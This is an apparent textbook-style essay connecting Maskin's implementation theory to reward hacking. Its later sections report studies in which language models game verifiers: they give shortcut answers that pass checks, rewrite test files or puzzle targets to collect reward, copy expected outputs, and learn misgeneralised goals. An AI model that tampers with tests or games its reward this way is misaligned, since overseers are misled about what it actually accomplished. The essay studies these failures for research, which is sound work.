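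Whether a rule is monotonic also depends on which outcomes are available. Suppose that Solomon can use money, that having the baby is worth 100 to the real mother and 60 to the impostor, and that the rule is still to give the baby to its mother free of charge. If the women act in state 2 as though Anne were the mother, Anne keeps the baby. Solomon could let Bets contest this by taking the baby and paying 80. She would gain 20 if she were the real mother and lose 20 if she were the impostor. This provides the missing preference reversal, so the rule is monotonic when money is available. The solution assumes that the real mother is willing to pay more than the impostor, and that both women can afford to pay as much as they are willing to.

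### A mechanism for every monotonic rule

Monotonicity is necessary, and Maskin showed that with at least three participants it is also sufficient if the rule satisfies *no veto power*, which means that the rule accepts any outcome that all participants, except possibly one, rank first. This condition holds automatically when the outcomes are divisions of goods and everyone wants more for themselves, because no two people then have the same favourite. It can be restrictive in elections.

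The proof uses one mechanism that works for every such rule. Each of the n participants announces an outcome, a state and a whole number from 1 to n.

| | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | All announce the same outcome a and state θ, and a is acceptable in θ | The outcome is a |
| Rule 2 | All but one make such an announcement | The dissenter gets the outcome he announced if it lies in his lower contour set at a in θ. Otherwise the outcome is a |
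| Rule 3 | In every other case | The sum of the numbers, divided by n, leaves a remainder that picks one participant, whose announced outcome is carried out |

Adding a third consumer, Eve, to the energy problem shows how the rules work. In both states she ranks coal first, then oil, gas and nuclear. The authority still wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. No two consumers share a favourite in either state, so the no-veto-power condition holds automatically.

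Suppose the state is 1 and all three announce "gas, state 2". Rule 1 would give them gas, which is wrong. Under rule 2, Bob may object and receive anything he would rank no higher than gas if state 2 were true, which means coal or nuclear. In state 1, nuclear is his favourite and gas is his last choice, so he asks for nuclear and gets it, and the joint lie is therefore not an equilibrium. In general, monotonicity guarantees that somebody can gain by objecting to any false consensus that leads to an unacceptable outcome.

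Rule 2 also keeps honesty an equilibrium, because no one gains by dissenting from a truthful announcement. If all three truthfully announce "oil, state 1", Alice would prefer gas, but she can't get it under the rule because she ranks it above oil in state 1. By dissenting, she could get only coal or nuclear, which she likes less than oil.

There remain the cases in which the participants don't agree. Suppose that a single participant dissents and rule 2 applies. Any of the others can then also break away, which brings in rule 3, and choose a number that makes himself the winner. If this is an equilibrium, none of them wants to do so, and therefore each of the n − 1 others must already be getting his favourite outcome. By no veto power, that outcome is acceptable. The same reasoning covers equilibria under rule 3. In the example, no such equilibrium exists at all, because the three consumers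 have three different favourites and at least two of them always want to change their numbers. (This leaves randomising aside.)

Rule 2 doesn't work with two participants. If Anne announces one state and Bets another, the designer can't tell which of them deviated. Maskin observes that adding a third person often makes an economic problem harder, but here it helps because the designer can identify a lone deviator. Full implementation with two participants is still possible in many cases, including the energy problem.

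No veto power is sufficient when combined with monotonicity, but it is not necessary. The rule that accepts every outcome that everyone likes at least as much as the status quo violates it and is still implementable. Moore and Repullo, Danilov and others later found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. Danilov's condition, which applies when there are three or more participants and any strict ranking is possible, is a stronger form of monotonicity.

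### The trouble with naming numbers

Under rule 3 the participants compete to name the winning number. Economists call this contest a *modulo game* when the numbers have an upper limit, as they do here, and an *integer game* when they have no limit and the highest number wins. The usual complaint is that such games leave participants with no stable choice of strategy. Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, sharpened this complaint by showing that, under a basic condition on preferences, mechanisms that use these games can implement any social choice rule, assuming only that people avoid weakly dominated strategies. He took the strength of this result as a sign that the mechanisms were at fault.

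The modulo game has a more specific defect. If the others pick their numbers at random, a participant's own number doesn't affect his chance of winning, so randomising can be stable after all. Maskin and Sjostrom confirm that the mechanism above can have unacceptable equilibria in randomised strategies. Maskin proposed a repair in which each participant names any positive whole number and submits a complete plan of what he would ask for against each possible consensus. He needs the plan because he can't tell which consensus he will face when the others randomise. This repair eliminates the bad equilibria, but it uses an integer game.

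One reply is that nobody proposes to use these mechanisms. Maskin and Sjostrom write that they are not meant to be realistic, only to show which rules some mechanism can implement, and that a designer with a particular application would look for something much simpler. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but a monotonic rule does not always have a sensible mechanism. Chen and colleagues recount an example of Jackson's with two participants and four outcomes, in which the rule is monotonic but every finite mechanism that implements it in unrandomised strategies has a bad randomised equilibrium.

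A better reply is to build mechanisms without such games, which economists have done for problems where the designer can use lotteries and money. In the finite mechanism of Chen and colleagues, each participant reports his own preferences and, separately, everyone's preferences. The designer draws two participants at random, treats the first participant's report on everyone as a claim about the state, and checks it against the second's report on himself. If someone with the second participant's reported preferences would object to the outcome for the claimed state, the designer delivers the test allocation instead. Bob no longer has to raise the objection himself, as he did under rule 2, because it follows automatically from his report on his own preferences.

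Two additions encourage participants to report truthfully. When reports conflict, the designer sometimes replaces the outcome with a lottery chosen from a menu according to the reported tastes, and the menu is designed so that reporting one's true tastes is strictly best. Participants also pay fines when their reports of everyone's tastes disagree. Chen and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, including randomised ones, all participants claim the same state and nobody's tastes provide an objection. By monotonicity the outcome is then right, and no money changes hands.

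So where lotteries and money are available, a designer can make every equilibrium good if and only if the rule is monotonic, even with two participants. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and that people value money at a constant rate. The version of Solomon's rule with payments is monotonic. With three or more participants and a rule that is already monotonic without money, the fines can be as small as the designer likes.

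Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, went further and required good outcomes in every *correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, a random device may privately recommend a strategy to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Monotonicity is again necessary and sufficient. The stronger guarantee is useful because players who follow a simple rule, moving towards whatever they regret not having done, are known to approach correlated equilibria. In the paper's simulations, a buyer and a seller who followed such a rule converged on the intended trade without knowing each other's preferences. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022) gives a finite mechanism for participants who may hold evidence about the state. The designer needs to know only a bound on how much the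 participants care about the outcomes.

### Ways round monotonicity

What can a designer do when her rule is not monotonic? The proof of necessity assumed that any Nash equilibrium might occur and that every equilibrium outcome has to be exactly right. Relaxing either assumption makes room for more rules. (So does assuming that some participants prefer honesty when a lie would gain them nothing.)

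Moore and Repullo relaxed the first assumption by having people move in turn. They look only at *subgame-perfect equilibria*, in which every player's plan is the best one at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This excludes threats that nobody would carry out. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) explain the method with an example from Hart and Moore. A seller has a good that is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. The buyer and seller both know the quality, but a court can't verify it. They want the buyer to pay what the good is worth.

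This rule isn't monotonic. It chooses "trade at 10" when the quality is low. When the quality is high, the seller likes that outcome as much as before and the buyer likes it more, so it hasn't fallen in either one's ranking. A monotonic rule would still choose it, but this rule sets the price at 14.

In the mechanism, the buyer first announces the quality. If he says "high", he pays 14 and gets the good. If he says "low", the seller may accept and sell at 10, or challenge him. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If he buys, the third party passes the fine on to the seller. If he refuses, the seller must also pay 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

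| Course of play | Buyer and seller get, high quality | Buyer and seller get, low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "high" | 0 and 14 | −4 and 14 |
| Buyer says "low", seller accepts | 4 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Seller challenges, buyer buys at 6 | −1 and 15 | −5 and 15 |
| Seller challenges, buyer refuses | −2 and −2 | −4 and −4 |

Suppose the quality is high and the buyer says "low". If challenged, he would buy, since buying gives him −1 and refusing gives him −2. The seller foresees this and challenges, because she gets 15 by challenging and 10 otherwise. The buyer foresees the challenge and says "high". If the quality is low, a challenged buyer would refuse, since refusing gives him −4 and buying gives him −5, so the seller doesn't challenge and the honest buyer pays 10. In both cases, the buyer tells the truth in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

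Another Nash equilibrium exists when the quality is high. The buyer says "low" and plans to refuse if challenged. The seller would get −2 from a refusal, so the seller lets him have the good at 10. Neither gains by changing plans alone. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because the buyer's plan is an empty threat.

In the same way, Moore and Repullo can implement almost any rule in problems that involve money or another divisible private good. With three or more participants, they can implement every rule that picks one outcome per state. Their general mechanisms are more complicated than the example, and the participants sometimes move simultaneously. The punishments can also destroy value, and two people who are about to lose 9 each have every reason to abandon the contract and agree on something else. Maskin and Sjostrom note that such mechanisms stop working if participants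 can renegotiate the bad outcomes. According to *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025), the general mechanism also doesn't prevent coordination failures when several outcomes are acceptable and participants must decide which one to announce.

Matsushima, and Abreu and Sen, relaxed the second assumption instead. In *virtual implementation*, the right outcome only has to occur with probability close to one, so the designer can use preference reversals that were of no use before. Suppose that in state 1 Solomon gives Anne the baby with probability 98%, gives it to Bets with probability 1% and has it cut with probability 1%. Moving the 1% from b to c makes this lottery worse for Anne in state 1 and better for her in state 2. Her change of mind about b and c, which was irrelevant when a was certain, now lowers the target lottery in her ranking,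 as monotonicity requires.

Under the general theorem, any rule that depends only on how people rank outcomes and lotteries is virtually implementable, provided there are at least three participants and none of them is indifferent among all the basic outcomes. But Solomon would have to be prepared to cut the baby one time in a hundred, even when everybody already knew whose it was. Aghion and colleagues list this as a weakness, because the participants would want to renegotiate whenever the lottery produced a bad result. They also cite Jackson's finding that the method breaks down under small departures from the standard assumption that people value lotteries by their average payoff.

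*Rationalizable implementation* is sometimes grouped with these methods, although it is more demanding than Nash implementation. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do, where the others also play best replies to their own beliefs, and so on. These beliefs need not be correct. Every Nash equilibrium strategy is rationalizable, and many other strategies can be too, so the designer has more behaviour to control.

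Rationalizable implementation requires little more than Maskin monotonicity. Xiong's *Rationalizable Implementation of Social Choice Functions* describes an earlier result by Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux. If the rule picks a different outcome in every state and never gives anyone their worst outcome, the necessary and sufficient condition is *strict* Maskin monotonicity. In the old state, the whistle-blower must strictly prefer the rule's choice to the test outcome, where the ordinary condition allows indifference. When nobody is ever indifferent, the two conditions coincide. Xiong found the exact condition without the two restrictions on the rule. It is more complicated because the order in which participants rule out bad strategies matters.

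### Small doubts about the state

The buyer and the seller were both certain of the quality, and each was certain that the other was. Aghion and colleagues found that the sequential mechanism fails in two ways if the buyer and the seller instead each receive a private signal that is almost always right.

The honest equilibrium can disappear. Suppose high and low quality are equally likely and the two signals disagree about once in a hundred times, almost always because the seller's signal is wrong. If the seller expects the buyer to be honest and he says "low" when her signal was "high", she concludes that his signal was "low". Since his signal is more reliable, she puts the probability of low quality at 99.5%. She then expects a challenge to bring her about −4 instead of 10, so she accepts. But a buyer who knows that she will always accept gains 4 by saying "low" when his signal is "high".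 Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which the players randomise comes close to it.

A bad equilibrium can also appear if, when the signals disagree, the one that indicates low quality is nearly always right. In it, the buyer always says "low", the seller never challenges, and the good always sells for 10. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would take it as a sign that her signal was "low". He would then believe that the quality was low, whatever his own signal, and refuse to buy. The seller expects this, so she doesn't challenge. The refusal was an empty threat when both were certain of the quality, but with a little doubt the buyer would carry it out.

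Aghion and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a sequential mechanism with finitely many states and strategies implements a non-monotonic rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium, Maskin's theorem implies that it can't also implement the rule in Nash equilibrium. It must therefore have a bad Nash equilibrium that subgame perfection excludes. With some arbitrarily small amount of doubt, that equilibrium is no longer excluded. Chung and Ely (2003) had already found a similar result for mechanisms that rely on people avoiding weakly dominated strategies.

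The theorem does not imply that every kind of doubt has this effect, or that people will settle on the bad equilibrium when it exists. But full implementation is meant to spare the designer from relying on people to avoid bad equilibria. If the designer wants the guarantee to hold when people are only nearly certain of the state, monotonicity is again necessary. It is also sufficient where lotteries and money are available, because Chen and colleagues prove that their finite mechanism still works under small doubts of this kind.

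## Reward functions that score intended and unintended solutions equally

Developers use the term "reward hacking" broadly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) applies it to any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward. It sorts the cases by whether the fault is in the reward itself or in the environment, where a glitch lets the agent bypass the challenge. Sorting them by which policies are optimal is more useful for telling whether all the optima are good or only some are.

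### Four situations under one name

The leap-year task can illustrate four situations. In every row, F still fixes the bug, S special-cases the year 1900, and N does nothing, but the reward changes.

| Situation | What earns reward | F | S | N | Optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | passing all three visible tests | 1 | 1 | 0 | F, S and every mixture of them |
| Misranking | the same, minus 0.01 per added line | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0 | only S |
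| Near optimum | the share of four tests passed, with 2100 as the fourth | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | only F |
| Training tie | right answers about 1900, 2000 and 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | F, S and every mixture, until a question about 2100 comes up |

In the second row, F adds three lines and S adds two. In the last row, the agent answers leap-year questions itself instead of editing a program, and F, S and N are the rules it might follow.

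The tie is the clear case of a reward with several optimal policies, some of which game it. Under the misranking, even the weaker claim, that some optimal policy is acceptable, is false. In the near-optimum row, every optimal policy is acceptable, and a model that settles on S has not found one.

The training tie depends on which questions the expected reward averages over. F and S are both optimal if it averages over only the three training questions, but only F is optimal if 2100 is included. The reward in this row is accurate, since S answers all three training questions correctly. In the plain tie, by contrast, a broken program receives the maximum reward.

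### A rule and a list that earn the same

Much of the recent evidence on ties comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer a language model gives and the result is the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) generalizes the leap-year result. If the verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, the expected reward depends only on how often it accepts a response, not on how many accepted responses are correct.

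The tie depends on the assumption that the verifier accepts every correct response. If the tests wrongly failed 5% of genuine fixes, perhaps because some runs time out, F would earn 0.95 on average while S still earned 1, and the reward would wrongly rank S above F.

What counts as an error also depends on what the designer wants. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a right answer reached by faulty steps is a success if the designer cares only about the answer, but an accepted error if the reasoning matters too.

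Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a task whose instructions make clear what the designer wants. A model reads descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and has to state a logical rule that explains the difference. If the eastbound train has a red car and the westbound train a blue one, a good answer is "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual verifier, which they call *extensional*, checks only that the answer gives each listed train the right label. "Train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" therefore also passes, although it explains nothing and can't classify a new train.

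They scored every answer a second time with an *isomorphic* verifier, which renames the trains and cars but keeps the colours and other attributes. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the extensional check and failed the isomorphic one. Each model made one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks.

| Model | Shortcuts in the 500 easier tasks | Shortcuts in the 500 harder tasks | Overall rate |
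|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 1 | 82 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 0.4% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 1.3% |
| OLMo-3 7B and 32B | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Eight models without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Some of the shortcuts were plain lists, while others looked like rules. Under one by GPT-5, a train goes east if it has any car on a list of particular cars.

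Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. All the shortcuts come from such models, although the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. But three of the eight RLVR entries show no shortcuts, so RLVR doesn't always produce them. The most informative comparison is between the two 32B OLMo models. OLMo-3.1 had the same setup as OLMo-3 but more RLVR, and only OLMo-3.1 took shortcuts, though just 13. Difficulty also matters. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano found a genuine rule for 3% and took a shortcut on 184.

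No model was earning reward during this test, so the counts can't show where the habit came from. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7B OLMo model for about 500 steps each, with identical settings except for the verifier. In the run with the extensional verifier, the scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. After that the extensional score kept climbing while the isomorphic score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points, where the highest possible reward was 10. In the run with the isomorphic verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

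Because the isomorphic score levelled off rather than falling, the model probably took most of its shortcuts on tasks it wasn't solving anyway. In the leap-year example, this corresponds to moving from N to S more than from F to S. The isomorphic verifier breaks the tie by giving no reward for a list of names, but some of the remaining optima can still be bad. A rule that fits the examples by coincidence passes both checks, so the gap between the two scores can't reveal it. The experiment is also small, with one run per verifier and a single type of task.

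### Solving the puzzle or editing the test

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the unintended solution is tampering with the task files. The model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, such as using 3, 5 and 7 to make 22 with 3 × 5 + 7. It can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test. It earns a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle, but also for changing the target to an easier one or rewriting the test so that it always reports success. The experimenters separately compute a *true reward*, which is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle, but they never use it in training.

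Eight small open models went through RLVR directly, and two of them learned to cheat. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 60.7% of puzzles, always by changing the target. The other six got better at the puzzle, although cheating would have paid just as well as solving it. (Which of two tied solutions a model ends up with depends partly on where it starts.)

Before RLVR, Khalifa and colleagues trained models to imitate 15,599 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Several models that had not cheated without this imitation training learned to cheat within about 100 steps of RLVR. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate reached 96.3%, always by tampering with the test file, while Llama 3.1-8B's stayed near zero. When the experimenters removed the cheating examples from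 the imitation data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated, and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest in the comparison.

Some models abandoned correct solutions that they had previously been finding. This can happen because cheating ties only with solving every puzzle. A model that solves 78% of the puzzles earns 0.78 on average by trying and 1 by rewriting the test. So even if a reward function scores the two ideal policies equally, it ranks a cheat that always works above the best honest policy that a model that sometimes fails can carry out.

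The habit also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, where the models, much like the leap-year agent, could see up to three tests per problem. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests, 41% copied expected answers into the program or used a similar trick, compared with 4% before any of this training. A language model classified the solutions, and its agreement with human raters was moderate to substantial.

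### A tie and a misranking compared

To compare how much harm ties and misrankings do, an experimenter needs to know the true reward of every answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can compute it. A *gate* is a list of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the target domain. The model explains a gate's decision by citing the features that led to it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can check them all to find the smallest sets of features that determine each decision. The true reward is high when the explanation cites all the features in such a set and few irrelevant ones.

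Arunkumar and colleagues then trained models against weaker checks while also recording the true reward. An *outcome-only* check tests whether the explanation gives the right decision, "allow" or "block". Faithful and unfaithful explanations both do, so they score the same. A *sufficiency* check tests whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features never makes a set less sufficient, so this check doesn't penalise padding.

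Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that cites two of them and nothing else has perfect precision and a recall of two thirds, for a true score of 0.8. An explanation that cites all three and five irrelevant ones has a precision of 3/8 and perfect recall, for a true score of about 0.55. The sufficiency check gives full marks to the padded explanation and less to the better one. (It also gives full marks to an explanation that cites exactly the right three, so at the very top there is still a tie.)

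Before training, they measured each check's *selection error*, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half an error. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps.

| Check used in training | Selection error | True reward before | True reward after | Final score on the check itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.731 | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) | same as the true reward |
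| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.731 | 0.714 | 1.000 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.731 | 0.667 | 0.940 |

The check with the larger selection error did less damage. A check that scores everything the same has a selection error of about one half and gives training no direction. With the larger-error check, all the explanations being compared earned the same reward in 137 of the 150 steps, and the model learned nothing from those steps. The sufficiency check is right about most pairs, but its errors consistently favour padding. In a second run with the sufficiency check, the number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 and the true reward ended at 0.639.

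The selection errors come from explanations written for 60 cases, and the true rewards from 96 cases about gates that the model had not seen in training. The fall in true reward from 0.731 to 0.714 could be chance, because it comes from a single run and the standard errors are about 0.02. The tie prevented the improvement that the model made with the exact check.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on other software and hardware and with a second model. The sufficiency check again led to lower true reward than the exact check in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The loss was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The outcome-only check was also more harmful than it first appeared. In one repeat it lowered true reward by 0.094, as much as the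 sufficiency check did, while the score on the check itself stayed at its maximum. This can happen because a flat reward doesn't penalise bad explanations, even though it doesn't favour them.

### Gaming that earns less than the best policy

Khalifa and colleagues also tried reducing the reward for cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, so that solving every puzzle became the only optimum. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating fell below 20% with each of these penalties, and larger penalties worked better, as the arithmetic suggests. A model that solves 60% of the puzzles still earns more reward on average by cheating than by trying when a cheat earns 0.75, but not when it earns 0.5. To apply the penalty, the designer needs only a way to detect edits to the files, and doesn't have to know the right answer.

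A model sometimes behaves in unintended ways even when only the intended behavior maximizes its reward. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a medical search agent, reports on a reward that scored correctness and formatting separately, so a correct, well-formatted answer scored highest. In training, the formatting score rose steadily while the correctness score fluctuated without a clear trend. Both scores rose after the developers gave credit for formatting only when the answer was correct. This change kept the same optimal answers but removed all reward for incorrect ones.

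*Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors. Smaller models often copied the reference program they were supposed to improve. The suggested explanation is that they could not write correct programs of their own, so the copies were probably the only attempts that earned any reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) mentions a training environment in which the intended behaviour and the hack can't coexist. The environment has local optima (policies that no small change improves) where training discourages the intended behaviour unless the designer penalises the hack.

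In the near-optimum row of the leap-year table, S is not a local optimum, since moving a little probability from S to F always raises the expected reward. But training uses only the outputs the model produces, so if the model almost never writes a genuine fix, the higher reward for one has almost no chance to affect training.

### Ties that break outside training

Researchers studied training ties under the name *goal misgeneralisation* before RLVR became common. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game whose only reward comes from reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the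 end, but it mostly ignored the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) emphasise that this can happen even when the designer's specification is correct. It becomes possible whenever two settings of a network's parameters both do well in training but behave differently in new situations. The network's built-in tendencies and chance then determine which one training produces. In one of their cases, which involves no reward, they showed a large language model ten worked examples of asking the user for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?". The examples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "always ask something first".

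*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reproduced the coin experiment with language models and multiple-choice mathematics. The correct option in training was always A, so solving the problem and picking A earned the same reward. On 135 test questions with shuffled options, Llama 3.1-8B picked A 94% of the time and answered 31% correctly, compared with 82% without this training. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy.

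The models may still have been able to do the mathematics. A language model acting as judge found that on about 66% of the questions, Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning reached the right answer but its final choice was wrong. A simpler check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, put the figure at 19%, so the true figure is unclear. Another 200 training steps with shuffled options repaired some models, but others still favoured A.

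It is hard to predict which of the tied goals an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze, and trained some of them to find a second object afterwards. Each agent then chose between two objects in 276 new environments. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Shape influenced choices more than colour did, and agents still valued features of the first goal after training on the second.

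Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite about shape and colour. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So it is not settled whether agents generally favour colour or shape, and a designer will probably find Brown and Young's result that early goals persist more useful.

The usual remedy is to train on cases where the two goals earn different rewards, as with the randomly placed coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such cases *distinguishing levels*. This requires the designer to be able to construct these cases and to know the right reward in each.

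*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the cameras will show if it carries out a given plan. Another part, the *reporter*, has access to what the first part has worked out and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

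Two different reporters give the same answers in all these cases. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* reports what a person who saw the video would conclude. Both have the same *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, just as F and S have the same reward. But if a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that nobody can tell, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

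In CoinRun, the designer could break the tie by moving the coin. Here, the two reporters differ only on cases that people get wrong. If the developers added these cases to the training data with their own mistaken answers, the human simulator would match those answers and the direct translator would not, so training would favour the wrong reporter instead of scoring the two equally. Christiano and colleagues point out that any human mistake in the existing data has the same effect.

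The Alignment Research Center's case is a thought experiment. It assumes, for simplicity, that the system and the people both reason with networks of probabilities, and it doesn't claim to know which reporter training would produce. The center later offered prizes for solutions. In *ELK prize results*, it writes that several proposals don't indicate whether training has produced a direct translator or a disguised human simulator.

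Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the argument from answers to motives. An AI system might behave well in training because it seeks to be deployed, because it seeks something that deployment would let it bring about, or because it has a mix of other motives that together produce the same behaviour. Selecting for behaviour in training can't distinguish between these motives.

### Why a tie may not count as hackable

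*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. Two reward functions are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies that they rank in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise they are *unhackable*. This is a different condition from every optimum being good.

One of the two reward functions is usually the *proxy*, which the designer uses in training, and the other is the true reward. In the leap-year task, suppose the true reward is 1 for a genuine fix and 0 for anything else.

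| Policy | Proxy (visible tests) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always F | 1 | 1 |
| Always S | 1 | 0 |
| Always N | 0 | 0 |
| F half the time, N half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Among the first three policies there is no strict reversal. F and S tie on the proxy, S and N tie on the true reward, and F beats N on both. So over these three policies the pair is unhackable, although always choosing S is optimal under the proxy and worthless to the designer. (If she considers S worse than N because it hides the bug, S and N are in strictly opposite orders and the pair is hackable.)

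Adding the fourth policy makes the pair hackable, because that policy does worse than "always S" on the proxy and better on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is typical. Over the set of all policies, including mixtures, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank every policy the same way. Looking only at policies that nearly maximise the proxy doesn't prevent hackability. In the example, choosing F 95% of the time and N otherwise earns 0.95 on both measures, and the two measures rank this policy and "always S" in opposite orders.

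The definition is strict because Skalse and colleagues don't assume that training reaches an optimum. They ask whether any improvement on the proxy could make the true reward worse, so a proxy can be hackable even when all its optima are good. In the near-optimum row of the first table, F is the only optimum, but switching from a policy that chooses F 40% of the time and N otherwise to "always S" raises the proxy reward from 0.7 to 0.75 and lowers the true reward from 0.4 to 0. An unhackable reward can also have bad optima. A constant reward is unhackable with respect to any true reward, and every policy is optimal under it.

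*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that comes closer to covering every optimum. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a *base policy*, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy, and the proxy is hackable if this is true of at least one of its optimal policies.

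Suppose the base model fixes the bug 20% of the time and otherwise does nothing. It never special-cases, so the proxy and the true reward agree on everything it does. "Always S" is optimal under the proxy but has a true reward of 0, below the base model's 0.2, so the proxy is hackable. If the base model never fixed the bug, its true reward would already be 0, and "always S" would not lower it. This would not count as reward hacking, even though the tie and the optima would be the same.

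## Requiring every optimal policy to be acceptable

A reward function that always returns 1 makes every policy optimal, including the intended one. A designer can therefore ensure that some optimal policy is acceptable without knowing anything about the task. This requirement can be strengthened in two ways. As before, O is the set of optimal policies and G is the set of policies the designer finds acceptable.

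| Demand | Condition | Counterpart in economics |
|---|---|---|
| Some optimum is acceptable | O and G overlap | Partial implementation |
| Every optimum is acceptable (the *subset* demand) | O is not empty and lies inside G | Weak implementation |
| The optima are exactly the acceptable policies (the *equality* demand) | O = G | Full implementation |

Suppose the leap-year function has two good repairs. F adds the century rule, and H replaces the function with a call to a well-tested library. The designer is content with either, and with any random mixture of the two. A reward that makes only F optimal meets the subset demand but not the equality demand. Meeting the subset demand is usually enough, but the equality demand still matters because ranking H below F steers the agent away from a good solution, and H may be the only one it can write.

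### Sets of policies that no reward can single out

The leap-year task has only one situation. When a task has several, the equality demand has a limit unrelated to gaming. Suppose an assistant writes a report every morning and every evening, each either short or long. The user wants one short and one long report each day, in either order.

The standard model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. The agent is always in one of finitely many *states*, here "morning" and "evening". (Economists instead use "state" to mean the facts that matter to the choice.) The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The *value* of a policy is its expected total reward, where a *discount factor* below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A *Markov reward* depends on the current state and action, and perhaps on the next state, but not on anything that happened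 earlier.

Let p and q be the rewards for a short and a long morning report, and r and s the rewards for a short and a long evening report. Four policies are *deterministic*, meaning they always take the same action in the same state. Each earns the following amount per day.

| | Short in the evening | Long in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Short in the morning | p + r (unacceptable) | p + s (acceptable) |
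| Long in the morning | q + r (acceptable) | q + s (unacceptable) |

The two acceptable policies together earn p + q + r + s, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal and earn V each, the unacceptable ones together earn 2V. Neither can earn more than V, so each earns exactly V and is optimal too. Discounting doesn't change this, because it scales the morning and evening rewards by the same factors under all four policies.

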